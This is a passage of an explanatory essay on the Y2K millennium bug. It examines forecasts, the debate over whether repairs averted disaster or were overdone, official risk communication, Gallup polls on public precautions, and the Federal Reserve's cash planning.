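Yardeni's way of revising his odds was also flawed. In January 1998, with his forecast at 40%, he wrote that he would most likely raise it to 60% if the next federal progress report was as worrying as the last. If he thought there was a three-in-four chance of making that increase, his forecast should already have been at least 45% (0.75 × 60%), even if a good report would have reduced it to zero.

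Most economists expected Y2K to have little economic effect. In May 1999 the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveyed 37 forecasters, who on average thought Y2K would add 0.3% to output in 1999 and subtract 0.3% in 2000, as firms stocked up and bought computers early. A Wall Street Journal survey of 54 economists found a similar pattern, with a somewhat larger loss in early 2000. Brown and Campbell, who report both surveys, wrote in November 1999 that Y2K would have no more than a "transient effect" on American growth.

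Their forecast was right, but it allowed for a lot of disruption. Their example of a transient shock was the 1998 stoppage at General Motors, which put 110,000 people out of work at its peak. National growth slowed from 5.5% in the previous quarter to 1.8%, but growth for the year matched the previous year's 3.9%. A Y2K failure on that scale would presumably have counted as transient. The surveys' smaller estimates can't really be checked because, as Brown and Campbell warned, nobody would be able to separate Y2K's effect on inventories and investment from everything else that affected them.

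Y2K precautions may have affected the economy in 2000 more than the failures did. One economist, in a review of his forecasts for the University of West Georgia (2000), argued that the large amount of money that entered the economy in late 1999 had intensified the stock market bubble. He wasn't sure there had been an alternative while the outcome of Y2K was in doubt.

### Calmer at home, more worried about abroad

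Official forecasts for the United States grew steadily more optimistic. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a congressional audit report from March 1998, said it was clear that agencies would not fix every critical system at their current pace, and that sectors from banking to emergency services were at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* reported that by the end of March 1999 the Federal Communications Commission was "guardedly optimistic" about telephones, and most hospitals had told their trade association that they expected to be ready. In April the President's Council called national failures in key infrastructure unlikely, and by August it had a "high degree of confidence" in power, banking, telephones and air travel. In November President Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*.

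By then officials also wanted to discourage hoarding, so they had reasons to sound calm regardless of the data. But private consultants had become less alarmed too. Gartner, which had raised alarms for several years, said in August 1999 that the new year would probably "go by somewhat unnoticed", apart from isolated problems.

The estimates for embedded chips are the best evidence that new data lowered the forecasts. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of these chips to fail. After looking at tests from the last quarter of 1999, analysts predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. That is a drop from at least 20,000 failures per million chips to 10. The early figure may have been too high partly because many chips only measure intervals, such as the time between two trains. Brown and Campbell explained that such a chip might go wrong if it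 was timing something at midnight, but could work correctly afterwards if it was switched off when the year changed. The lower rate was still a prediction from tests, and nobody counted how many chips failed.

Forecasts for other countries did not become calmer in the same way. In February 1999 the Senate committee repeated Gartner's estimate that Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, two of America's largest oil suppliers, were 12 to 18 months behind the United States. In September the committee wrote that some leading trading partners would probably suffer significant disruption, and that some developing countries might ask for humanitarian help. The National Intelligence Council, which pools the views of American intelligence agencies, told Congress in October that Russia would probably have the most widespread and persistent failures of any country. A London firm suggested that the world's 20 busiest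 seaports might face delays averaging 12 days.

Almost none of this happened:

- **Russia:** a boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in the far east without heat, telephone switches failed in the Sverdlovsk region and the city of Orenburg, and a nuclear plant's management system malfunctioned.
- **Venezuela:** a laboratory analyser stopped working, and staff at an aluminium plant had to step in when its temperature monitoring system shut down.
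- **Saudi Arabia:** some medical equipment had date problems, and a university had trouble with student transcripts.
- **Seaports:** the list includes a customs fault at a port in Brazil, but no long delays at any major port.

The Senate committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" but the good results at home "not unexpected". The second description slightly overstates the committee's foresight, since a year earlier it had seen no convincing evidence that the problem was well in hand. The contrast is still fair, because officials corrected their forecasts before 1 January 2000 only where they had regular readiness reports.

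The committee gave four possible reasons for its mistake. Outsiders knew little about how automated other countries' power and telephone systems were. Countries that started late worked faster than expected in the last two months, using tools and experience from those that had started earlier, and some just set their clocks back. Multinational companies pushed their host countries to prepare. Contingency plans such as manual operation worked better than expected. The first reason seems the most important for forecasting. Gartner's "12 to 18 months behind" estimated compliance, and nobody could turn it into a forecast of failures without knowing how many vital systems used dates.

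Some forecasts about other countries were accurate. The intelligence council correctly judged that serious failures in international payments, shipping and oil deliveries to the United States were unlikely. It also warned that countries with a lot of Soviet equipment were vulnerable, and a fault at a nuclear plant in Ukraine did cut power generation by 45% (presumably at that plant). Brown and Campbell correctly predicted that foreign failures would do little harm to the American economy. They reasoned that a country could do significant harm only if it relied heavily on computers, was badly prepared, mattered a great deal to American trade, and had close links to American systems. Canada met all of these conditions except poor preparation. Russia was badly prepared, but it bought less than 0.2% of American exports. Brown and Campbell found no country that met all four conditions, so they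 could make a sound forecast for the United States without knowing exactly what would fail abroad.

The number of reported faults is a poor measure of how badly each country fared. The committee's list has 24 entries for Japan and five for Russia, although American officials had rated Japan as much better prepared. Japan had more computers that could fail, and its companies and ministries may also have been more willing to report problems.

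### What forecasters had to gain

Consultants and software vendors earned money from Y2K. Yardeni wrote that by early 1998 investors had sharply bid up the shares of firms selling repair tools. Some people called the whole problem a hoax to sell computer equipment, but the Senate committee rejected that claim.

Gartner's change of view in August 1999, months before the deadline, is weak evidence against a commercial bias because most of the money had already been spent. IDC, another technology research firm, estimated that about 70% of American spending on Y2K between 1995 and 2001 took place before 1999. Gartner therefore had little revenue to lose by being calm, and it risked some embarrassment if it stayed alarmed.

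The cost estimates don't settle the matter either. Brown and Campbell put American spending at about $100 billion and were confident that it would be at least $50 billion and probably no more than $150 billion. IDC later estimated $134 billion, and Gartner $150–225 billion. Gartner advised clients on Y2K, so a sceptic would expect its figure to be the highest. But the official $100 billion figure relied partly on company filings, which the Federal Reserve analysts who used them thought might understate private spending. Nobody could cleanly separate Y2K repairs from ordinary upgrades, so the true cost remains unknown.

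Yardeni worked for a bank and did not sell repairs, but he gained attention from his forecast and also used it to campaign. He wanted every country to set up a "Y2K War Council", and suggested studying a week-long worldwide holiday so that computers would not face a full load at the rollover. He wrote that he gave a probability to convey his "level of conviction and concern". Someone who states odds for that purpose has a reason to state them high, and would be pleased if people acted on the forecast and prevented what it predicted.

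Norvig complains that Yourdon, who wrote books for a living, had made failed predictions about American programmers in an earlier book and responded by writing another, which said that American programming was doing fine. A bad forecast evidently did not have to end a writer's career and could even lead to another book.

The companies that supplied readiness data had reasons both to overstate and to understate their readiness. Brown and Campbell pointed out that publicity encouraged them to sound more confident than the facts justified. The threat of lawsuits encouraged caution, and in one survey 22% of firms said they were in better shape than their lawyers allowed them to say. These pressures may have partly cancelled out, but nobody measured the effect of publicity, so forecasters couldn't know whether to adjust the figures up or down.

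Officials had an interest in how the Y2K effort was judged. Senator Bennett said the problems could have been catastrophic without the work of businesses and government and his committee's efforts to draw attention to the risk, according to Deseret News. The committee, which had helped lead the campaign, concluded in its final report that the spending had been necessary and included a section on its own contributions.

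## Did the repairs prevent a Y2K disaster, or was the danger overstated?

The repairs probably prevented serious trouble in some critical systems, but organisations also spent a great deal on ordinary systems that they could have fixed after a fault appeared. Nobody knows how large a disaster the repairs prevented, because few people recorded what the faults would have done.

The officials who had run the campaign were much surer that the repairs had prevented a disaster. Bruce McConnell, who directed the UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), said that millions of officials, managers and technicians had "averted that crisis". *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) quotes John Koskinen, the White House's Y2K chief, as saying that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". Nobody can check that claim directly. The indirect evidence comes from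 the faults that engineers found in tests and from the experience of firms and countries that did less.

### What the testers found

Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, makes the best case for the repairs. Martyn Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work and later audited the programme at Britain's air traffic control service. He gives examples of faults that owners found before the date:

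- Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that the Rapier anti-aircraft missile system would have stopped working.
- A Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down.
- Chrysler set the clocks forward at an assembly plant, and the security system would not let anyone in or out.
- Visa found that a tenth of its card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999.
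- BP Exploration found an error on its oil platforms and told its consultants that this one discovery justified the whole programme.

Some faults caused trouble before anyone found them. In the last days of December 1999, card terminals across Britain that looked four working days ahead began rejecting valid cards, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. Thomas also cites an aluminium plant whose control system stopped on the last day of 1996, damaging equipment, because its program mishandled the 366th day of a leap year. This was not a Y2K failure, but it shows that a date fault can cause physical damage in a factory.

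These examples show that some important systems had dangerous faults, but not how common such systems were, because testers who found no faults had no examples to report. Results from the food company Kraft are more useful because they include the systems that passed. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, would have malfunctioned in 2000. Kraft could not have identified those three without checking the rest. A fault might have forced it to stop a production line and destroy the food, but stopping three lines would not have been a national disaster.

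The Swedish reactor also failed safely, by shutting down. One such shutdown is a nuisance for a power company, but a dozen on the same winter night could cause a blackout. Thomas's case therefore depends heavily on common-cause failure, which he says set Y2K apart from familiar software errors.

### The case for fixing on failure

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 1999, and still argues, that most owners should have waited for faults to appear and then repaired them, a policy known as "fix on failure". He makes an exception for critical systems that must run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation. He points out that computers go wrong all the time and that organisations are used to coping. Where a failure would be unacceptable, engineers usually install an independent backup or design the equipment to fail safely, like level-crossing barriers that drop if the power goes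 off.

Quiggin also thought that events in 1999 had already shown the danger to be small. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and he knew of no critical system that had failed as a result. The research firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999. Quiggin reasoned that 2000 should therefore have roughly twice as many critical failures as 1999, which would still be none.

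This is a good argument against many failures but a weaker one against a few. Suppose ten critical systems were going to fail, each with a 35% chance of doing so in 1999. The chance that none would fail that year is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%. If only two were going to fail, the chance is 42%. The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent and that accounting programs that look ahead are a fair guide to control systems that use only today's date. The people who feared a breakdown at midnight were mostly worried about control systems.

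Quiggin's evidence about small firms is stronger. When asked afterwards why small businesses had reported so few failures, the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion noted that over 70% of companies had experienced Y2K glitches before the rollover without the public noticing. Quiggin replies that these companies had evidently fixed faults as they occurred, and that this approach had worked.

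Fixing systems only after they fail doesn't work when nobody notices the failure. From January 2000, a computer system called PathLAN, used in nine British hospitals, miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. According to Thomas, the fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. PathLAN did not obviously need to run continuously, so Quiggin's exception for critical systems might not have covered it.

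Even an obvious failure can do harm if repairs take time. Quiggin's *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the rollover, drew a reply from a software engineer who had found Y2K faults while working on medical laboratory systems. The engineer pointed out that samples perish and some tests are urgent, so a laboratory that stops for repairs soon has a backlog that it must also clear quickly.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin agrees that owners had to repair critical systems. Thomas agrees that people exaggerated the threat, some to sell equipment and some to get managers' attention. Thomas also says that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. Most of the disagreement is about ordinary systems. Quiggin, who sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, remembers official advice to check even the microwave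 ovens.

### The countries that did little

Quiggin's best-known argument is that countries that did little to prepare also suffered little. Italy had no serious disruption, although its official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999 and the committee's head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The British campaign group Taskforce 2000 had advised travellers to avoid Italy around the New Year, and in a Gallup poll on 28 December 1999, 70% of Americans thought major problems were likely in other countries.

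In an interview with the US government's Office of International Information Programs (2000), Koskinen said that developing countries had few problems because they relied less on digital technology and could apply lessons learned elsewhere. Quiggin accepts that very poor countries had few computers to fail, but calls the argument absurd for Italy. He adds that less advanced countries should have had more trouble, because they relied more on programs from the 1970s and 1980s. That may be true of countries that bought mainframes early and never replaced them, but countries that computerised late would have had few such programs. According to Umpleby's *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017), Russia and Ukraine had vulnerable power stations, but staff could run them by hand.

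Late starters also paid less. In 1996 the estimated cost of repairing business software was $1–2 a line, and people expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Thomas says it fell to a few pennies because automated tools had improved so much. At those prices, repairing an accounting program with 300,000 lines would have cost $300,000–600,000 in 1996 and perhaps $10,000 later. Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait too. In hindsight, it could have saved money by waiting, but Australian officials who believed the forecasts expected waiting to cost more. And if every country had waited, nobody would have paid for the tools.

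Late starters also relied on some systems that other people had repaired. Umpleby, a management scholar who had followed Y2K closely, reports that when Italy's coordinator asked the main utilities about their progress, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently worked with the utilities without telling the government. The control systems that worried engineers most balanced loads in power, water and gas networks. Only six to eight manufacturers made these systems, so one manufacturer's fix could protect utilities in many countries.

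Quiggin objects that such borrowing is inconsistent with the official view that owners had to check vast numbers of individual devices. But once early starters had published lists of vulnerable equipment, others could limit their checks to the equipment on those lists. Umpleby heard much of this at a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000, and the managers had an incentive to believe that their work had mattered. However, American embassies had heard similar accounts before the rollover, in the autumn of 1999, when multinationals with their own money at risk told them that local utilities were in good shape.

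Saying that Italy "did little" also exaggerates its difference from the United States. Thomas cites estimates by the research firm IDC that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999 and the United States $34 billion. That was $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States, using telephone lines as a rough guide to how many digital systems a country had. The 1999 figures understate the gap, because Americans had done most of their spending earlier. IDC's later estimate of total American spending, $134 billion, comes to about $780 a line. Even if Italy had spent nothing in any other year, it would have spent about an eighth as much per line as the United States.

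After these corrections, the comparison no longer shows that the danger was imaginary. Quiggin writes that Italy repaired only critical systems, which is close to the policy he recommends, so Italy is decent evidence that his policy would have been enough. But Italy's experience doesn't show what would have happened to a modern country that left its power stations, telephones and banks unrepaired, and no such country is known.

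The most reliable comparison is within the English-speaking countries, where many small firms and schools did nothing to prepare and had few problems when they reopened in January. An article in The Conversation, an academic news site, argued that software patches issued worldwide had protected those who did not prepare. Repairs by larger organisations also kept small firms' electricity and banks working. But nobody else had repaired a small shop's own stock records or a school's old timetable program, and these shops and schools mostly managed.

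### How far should a quiet New Year change someone's mind?

We can work this out with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here, "serious" means that, without repairs, Y2K failures would have cut off power, telephones or payments in many places for days. The probabilities below are invented.

1. Start with even odds that the danger was serious.
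2. If it was serious but owners made repairs, the chance of a quiet New Year at home is 0.8. If it was never serious, the chance is 0.99.
3. The odds after a quiet New Year at home are 1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.99 = 0.81, which is a probability of about 45%.

A quiet New Year in a country that made repairs is therefore very weak evidence, because both sides expected it, but quiet in countries that did little is much stronger evidence. If the chance of quiet in those countries is 0.2 if the danger was serious and 0.95 if it was not, the odds that it was serious fall to 0.81 × 0.2 ÷ 0.95 = 0.17, a probability of about 15%. Someone who began undecided should then mostly agree with Quiggin.

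But the 0.2 assumes that those countries were exposed to the same danger and left it alone. If they had fewer old programs, cheaper tools and utilities that multinationals had already helped, quiet was quite likely even if the danger was serious:

| Chance of quiet abroad if the danger was serious | Final probability that it was serious |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 37% |
| 0.95 | 45% |

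In the last row, quiet abroad is equally likely either way, so it doesn't change the probability. That assumption is about right for a very poor country with few computers. For Italy, 0.5 to 0.7 seems more reasonable, which leaves the probability at 30–37%. The sceptics' evidence still matters, but much less than it did at first.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely someone thought the danger was to begin with. With the 0.5 figure, someone who was 80% sure of the danger in 1999 should still be 63% sure, while someone who was 20% sure should fall to 10%. Quiggin wrote 25 years later that hardly anyone had changed their mind, and on this evidence people could reasonably disagree for that long.

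We also can't judge from the final probability whether the spending was worthwhile, because owners had to decide before they knew the outcome and could have repaired only some systems. Suppose they faced a 50% chance of a $400 billion loss, or an expected loss of $200 billion. Repairing critical systems costs $30 billion and reduces the expected loss by $180 billion. Repairing everything else costs $70 billion and reduces it by at most the remaining $20 billion. The whole programme looks like a good investment because it costs $100 billion and saves up to $200 billion, but at least $50 billion of the spending is wasted. If the real figures were similar, Thomas and Quiggin could both be largely right.

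### Why so few people argued for doing less

Quiggin thinks managers overspent because they had little to gain from questioning the repairs. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if anything broke, while one who repaired everything could say that the repairs had worked. Quiggin also blames the threat of lawsuits, especially in English-speaking countries. He gives little weight to lobbying by consultants and vendors, who in his view mainly took advantage of an existing fear.

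Managers had mostly neglected the problem a few years earlier, but auditors helped change that. Thomas says that by 1997 most audit firms had told clients to get their critical systems certified or risk having their accounts questioned. After that, managers found inaction harder to justify than spending.

*A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) treats Y2K as an example of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a possible danger before science is certain of it. Phillimore and Davison found this surprising because the governments and corporations that championed Y2K repairs routinely opposed precaution on problems such as global warming. Davison later gave the online magazine Slate several reasons for the difference: Y2K had a fixed deadline, the computer industry was used to constant upgrades, and people saw the bug as a simple design error that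 did not make them question their way of life.

The political scientist Kevin Quigley studied Y2K precautions at two American agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In *Planning for the Worst, Bringing Out the Best?* (2008), he concluded that planning for the worst taught officials a lot about how complex systems depend on one another. But it could also lead them to reject reasonable attempts to moderate the response, and to ignore other uses for the money and staff. The second criticism applies more strongly to the Bureau, which publishes statistics, than to the FAA, which keeps aircraft apart. Chris Bellamy reviewed Quigley's *Responding to Crises in the Modern Infrastructure* (2008), which compares the American and British programmes, and wrote that governments had overreacted but "perhaps, also successfully headed-off" a disaster.

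### Y2K's reputation as a hoax

Public opinion was more settled. Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2004), an earlier version of his article, reports a survey in which 63% of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers said Y2K had been mostly hype. Quiggin also looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K. More than 100 either used it as an example of an unfounded scare or referred to the boom in equipment sales it caused. He counted the two together, so it is unclear how many called it a false alarm.

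Y2K's reputation as a false alarm matters because people use it against other warnings. The Conversation reported that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite Y2K as proof that experts are unreliable, and Thomas objects to this use. Slate noted that Y2K had become a punch line. The economist Arthur (2000) answered this kind of hindsight in *The last word on Y2K* with a parable about a town that pays rat preventers before the year 1000 and then complains that there were no rats.

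The campaigners deserve some of the blame. Thomas thinks some exaggeration was necessary to get people to act, and it may have been, but it also gave sceptics plenty of frightening, failed predictions to quote. Researchers on false alarms have studied whether memories of such predictions make people ignore later warnings.

Quiggin does not think his scepticism about Y2K should extend to climate change. In *An echo of Y2K*, written as John Q (2009), he called climate change "all too real" and complained that officials had based the big Y2K decisions on anecdotes and reports from consultants with an interest in the answer. The quality of the evidence and the independence of its sources seem a much better test of a warning than whether an earlier, unrelated warning came true.

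### The records that would have helped

Quiggin overstates a little when he says that nobody seriously evaluated the spending afterwards. He notes that Australia, which had spent an estimated A$12 billion, produced a 17-page official report with no analysis of costs and benefits. But a National Academies study of the US Air Force's Y2K work lists two retrospective reviews, one by the auditors at GAO and one by the research organisation RAND. In the RAND review, *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Mussington (2002) asked directly whether the effort had been justified, drawing on earlier literature, interviews and a workshop with people who had done the repairs. Mussington could not supply the missing measurements and called for research to provide "real data and models".

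Owners could have cheaply collected some evidence of what would have failed without repairs. Before repairing a system, they could have kept a copy of the old software and run it in a test environment with the clock set to 2000. If the US government had done this for 500 systems chosen at random from its list of about 6,200, and 20 had stopped working, it could have estimated that 4% would have failed without repairs, give or take about two percentage points. Testers would also have needed to record what each fault would have done, how soon anyone would have noticed it, and how long a repair would have taken. A count of stopped systems would miss how long a fault like PathLAN's could go unnoticed.

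Governments could also have followed up with the firms they had surveyed about readiness in 1999. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unprepared firms had lost a day's trade in January 2000, compared with 20 of 1,000 prepared ones. That gap would be too large to attribute to chance, though the prepared firms might have differed in other ways, such as already having better computer staff. Finally, owners would have had to record spending on critical systems separately from other spending, and repairs separately from upgrades they would have bought anyway.

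## What were people told about Y2K, and what did they do?

American officials tried to make managers worry about Y2K without frightening everyone else. They spent most of 1998 pressing companies and agencies to repair their computers, and around the end of that year they began telling households that daily life would go on much as usual. Most households did nothing, about a quarter stored some food or water, and there was no run on the banks. Officials probably had some influence on which precautions people chose, but less on public worry, which mostly fell before they made their most reassuring statements.

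### From managers to households

In February 1998, President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, led by John Koskinen (Nextgov, *White House Turns Attention to Local Government Y2K Crisis; Forms Federal Council*, 1998). His administration said the repairs were probably "the single largest technology management challenge in history", according to Michigan Public's *Y2K seems like a joke now*. At first the council mainly addressed people who ran computers. In its press releases, it announced a national campaign in July 1998, beginning with the electric power industry, and an effort that December to help industry groups share information.

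The government began addressing households at the turn of the year. On 28 December 1998, Clinton announced that Social Security, the federal pension system, was ready. On 7 January 1999, the council opened a free telephone line for consumers, with support from the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency. By mid-April the line had received more than 100,000 calls, only about one for every thousand American households. Koskinen had told Congress in January that public overreaction was in some ways the greatest challenge. According to Umpleby, public officials feared panic.

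Koskinen repeated the point about overreaction on 4 November 1999, but said he didn't want complacency either. To support his forecast that the main national systems would work, he cited industry reports that 99% or more of the electricity supply and the banks were ready. The text published by International Information Programs also includes his warning that "not every system will be fixed before January 1". Six days later, Clinton forecast "no major national breakdowns". He went further than Koskinen, saying that everything from air traffic control to Social Security payments would work exactly as it should, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Offers Assurances on Y2K Fixes* (1999). That was not quite true, because the system that detects wind shifts near airports stopped at eight sites at the rollover.

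Officials kept warning managers. On the day of Clinton's forecast, Koskinen said that small businesses taking a wait-and-see approach "are asking for trouble", and the council reported that many local services were late with their preparations. Households therefore heard that the country was ready but their own town might not be. This was accurate, but they had to find out about their town for themselves.

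Some computer specialists distrusted the official reassurances. A 1999 column in Communications of the ACM argued that cynics might call the government's "stay-calm message" misleading, because agencies had no common definition of compliance and few independent checks. The column also complained that a new law barred the public from the council's meetings, and that legislators were increasingly discussing the details in classified sessions. The complaint about secrecy was strong, since officials were asking people to trust readiness figures that most of them could not check.

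### Three days of food and water

The council published its fullest advice at the beginning of November 1999, in a booklet called *Y2K and You* and a checklist. Koskinen expected any disruptions to be short, like those after a storm, and the advice was much what a family might hear before one:

- Have at least three days' supply of food and water for the holiday weekend.
- Keep copies of important records from before and after 1 January.
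- Ask manufacturers whether home electronic equipment is ready.
- Refill prescriptions when five to seven days' supply remains.
- List the numbers of local hospitals, police and fire departments, in case the emergency line is slow.
- Read the notices from local banks, shops and utilities, and adjust these steps to suit.

Koskinen also told people to prepare early, because shops could run short if everyone waited until the last moment. The checklist expanded on earlier guidance, but it came out rather late, two months before January 1, 2000.

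Clinton made the advice less clear. When a member of the public asked him about it at an online town hall on 8 November, he answered, "I wouldn't hoard food and I wouldn't hide." Two days later Koskinen suggested storing a weekend's food and water. Both men could have been right, since storing food for a weekend is not really hoarding, but the Los Angeles Times contrasted their remarks, and readers could easily have done the same.

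To handle such differences, risk communication consultant Peter Sandman had advised officials in *Y2K: A Risk Communication Perspective* to recommend one set of precautions to most people, a larger set to anyone who was really worried, and a minimal set to anyone who thought Y2K was nonsense. A worried family could then do more without having to decide that the government was wrong.

### The community meetings

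Koskinen thought the most serious domestic risks were local. In March 1999 he promised communities materials for discussing these risks and praised places including Norfolk, Nebraska, for their work with the public, according to Nextgov's *Smaller Communities Weak Link in Y2K Chain* (1999). Norfolk's officials had also diverted money from a new mug-shot system to gas masks, riot gear and night-vision scopes, according to the Communications of the ACM column. In May the council began giving out free kits for "Community Conversations", at which residents could question their utilities, banks and local officials. At least 12 meetings were scheduled for that summer, with state governments taking the lead. Koskinen said the aim was not "to be cheerleaders or to present a false sense of security", according to Government Executive's *Y2K czar calls for local discussions* (1999).

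Independent preparedness groups had some influence on these meetings. The council sent a draft of its guide to at least four organisers. One of them, Steve Davis of Coalition 2000, wrote that the council "got an earful" and produced a dramatically better version. Others thought such events did little except soothe people. Mick Winter, whose group had supported a town hall in Napa, California, complained that local government, utilities, banks and hospitals had lined up to reassure everyone. The Co-Intelligence Institute, which encouraged communities to prepare together, published both comments.

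The groups differed from the government mostly over who should prepare. The council's checklist was meant to help a family manage for a few days until services came back, while the groups wanted whole neighbourhoods to be ready. In Boulder, Colorado, one project set up in a shopping mall with exhibits on food storage, and a visiting resident asked people whether they really wanted to be the only house with lights on. In Utne Reader's *Leaders on Y2K Preparedness Gloomy Over Drop in Public Interest*, an organiser in Sedona, Arizona, complained that the town had one day's water in storage and had done nothing to promote neighbourhood readiness, despite spending $100,000 on its infrastructure. Three days' water per household would have been little protection in a town like that if its supply had failed for long.

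A few people went much further than the council or the groups. One California programmer told NPR, the public radio network, that he had bought a mobile home, a generator and a year's supply of dehydrated food.

### The Gallup polls

In June 1998 the polling company Gallup found that one in five Americans expected Y2K to cause major problems in their own lives (*Most Americans Calm And Collected*). It asked the same questions up to five more times between December 1998 and December 1999. The figures in the table come from Gallup's *American Concern About Y2K Continues to Drop* (1999).

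| Share of Americans who... | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| had heard "a great deal" about Y2K | 39% | 56% | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 12% | 7% |
| expected major problems personally | 14% | 9% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| thought banking systems likely to fail | 63% | 55% | 48% | 38% | 34% |
| would stockpile food and water (from a list) | 26% | 39% | 36% | 40% | 42% |
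| would stock up on food (in their own words) | not published | 22% | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| would withdraw a large amount of cash | 31% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| would withdraw all their money | 16% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| would avoid flying | 47% | 54% | 43% | 55% | 51% |

People heard more about Y2K over the year and worried about it less, but the share who planned to stockpile food and water rose.

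The share of people who reported preparing for Y2K depended heavily on how Gallup asked. Half the sample chose from a list of precautions, and in December 42% of them said they had stockpiled food and water or would do so. The other half described their plans in their own words, and only 20% mentioned food. Gallup (1999) had written in November that the open question was likely to predict behaviour better, and it did.

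The wording of poll questions had an even larger effect on the expectations people reported. In mid-December, 7% of Americans said that Y2K would cause major problems. On 28 December, 37% said that major problems in the United States were likely, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*. The difference probably came from the questions rather than from a panic between the two polls. The first question asked people to choose between major problems, minor problems and none, while the second asked how likely major problems were, and 30 of the 37 percentage points were people who answered "somewhat likely". Someone who saw a one-in-three chance of major problems could honestly have answered "minor problems" to the first question and "somewhat likely" to the second.

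### What people had done by the end

According to Tedium (2016), Koskinen told Reuters on 31 December that he had no reports of significant changes in how people were buying food, medicines or petrol. According to CBS News' *Poll*, after the date had passed, about a quarter of Americans said they had stocked up on food or water, and 61% said they had done nothing to prepare. Both accounts could be true if most of that quarter bought only a little extra over several months. In an earlier CBS News poll, 56% had said they were doing nothing, so there was no great last-minute rush.

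Many of those who did nothing apparently felt safe. *Rejection of crisis information* (2009) reports that people surveyed in a southern state two months before January 1, 2000 were fairly apathetic and saw no risk to themselves. When YouGov later polled Americans aged 30 and over, only 7% remembered their families stockpiling supplies, but by then memories had faded, many of the adults of 1999 had died, and some of those polled had been small children at the time.

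Some people prepared because of what they thought others would do. In a Chicago-area poll in early December, 40% planned to store bottled water, 34% food and 36% extra cash. Many respondents expected no computer trouble but wanted to be ready in case their neighbours emptied the supermarkets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999).

### A bank run with working computers

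The same reasoning is much more dangerous at a bank, because banks lend out most of their deposits and keep only a small part as cash. If enough customers fear that cash machines will fail and withdraw their money at once, even a bank with perfect software can run out of notes. Customers who never worried about computers then have a good reason to withdraw theirs too. In a speech extract collected by Wrightson, one central banker called the public's response the "most important single element" in getting through Y2K and said banking was the clearest example.

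In December 1998, 16% of respondents to a Gallup poll said they would withdraw all their money. As a rough illustration, if 16% of 100 million households had each withdrawn $10,000 (an invented average), they would have needed $160 billion in notes. The US Federal Reserve then had about $150 billion in its inventory.

The Fed planned to raise its cash inventory by $50 billion, to $200 billion. Its officials didn't expect people to cash out their savings, but thought they might want some extra money for groceries, as they do before a hurricane or a blizzard, according to American Banker. The Fed ordered 11 billion notes worth $267 billion for the 1999 fiscal year, but that order also covered ordinary needs, so the planned $50 billion increase is a better measure of the Y2K precaution. For the following year it ordered nine billion notes worth only $67 billion, because it already had enough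 $50 and $100 notes (Federal Reserve, 1999). The authorities stored some of the money at secret sites, and banks had booked every armoured car in the country months ahead, according to CBS News' *The Y2K Dash For Cash*.

Demand for extra cash turned out to be modest. Gallup's *Y2K and the Banking Industry* (1999) reports on interviews with 2,653 adults, conducted for the Fed in March 1999. The share who would definitely or probably take out extra cash fell from 62% in that survey to 39% when it was repeated in October, and most of those planning a withdrawal wanted less than $500, according to the Federal Reserve's *Gallup poll reports public confidence in banking Y2K readiness* (1999). If 39 million households had taken $500 each, they would have needed about $20 billion, well within the extra $50 billion.

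In the last quarter of 1999 the Fed sent banks and credit unions about $80 billion, compared with $23 billion a year earlier, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Federal Reserve Reports Just One Year 2000 Glitch* (2000). Some of it may have been for Christmas shopping, and much of it never reached the public. One California bank raised the cash in its vaults by about 50% but saw only a handful of large withdrawals, mostly by people going abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Y2K Fears Subside, So Do Cash Demands*. Deseret News reported that Senator Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, said about $70 billion set aside for Y2K never left the Fed. Nobody seems to have measured how much households took out.

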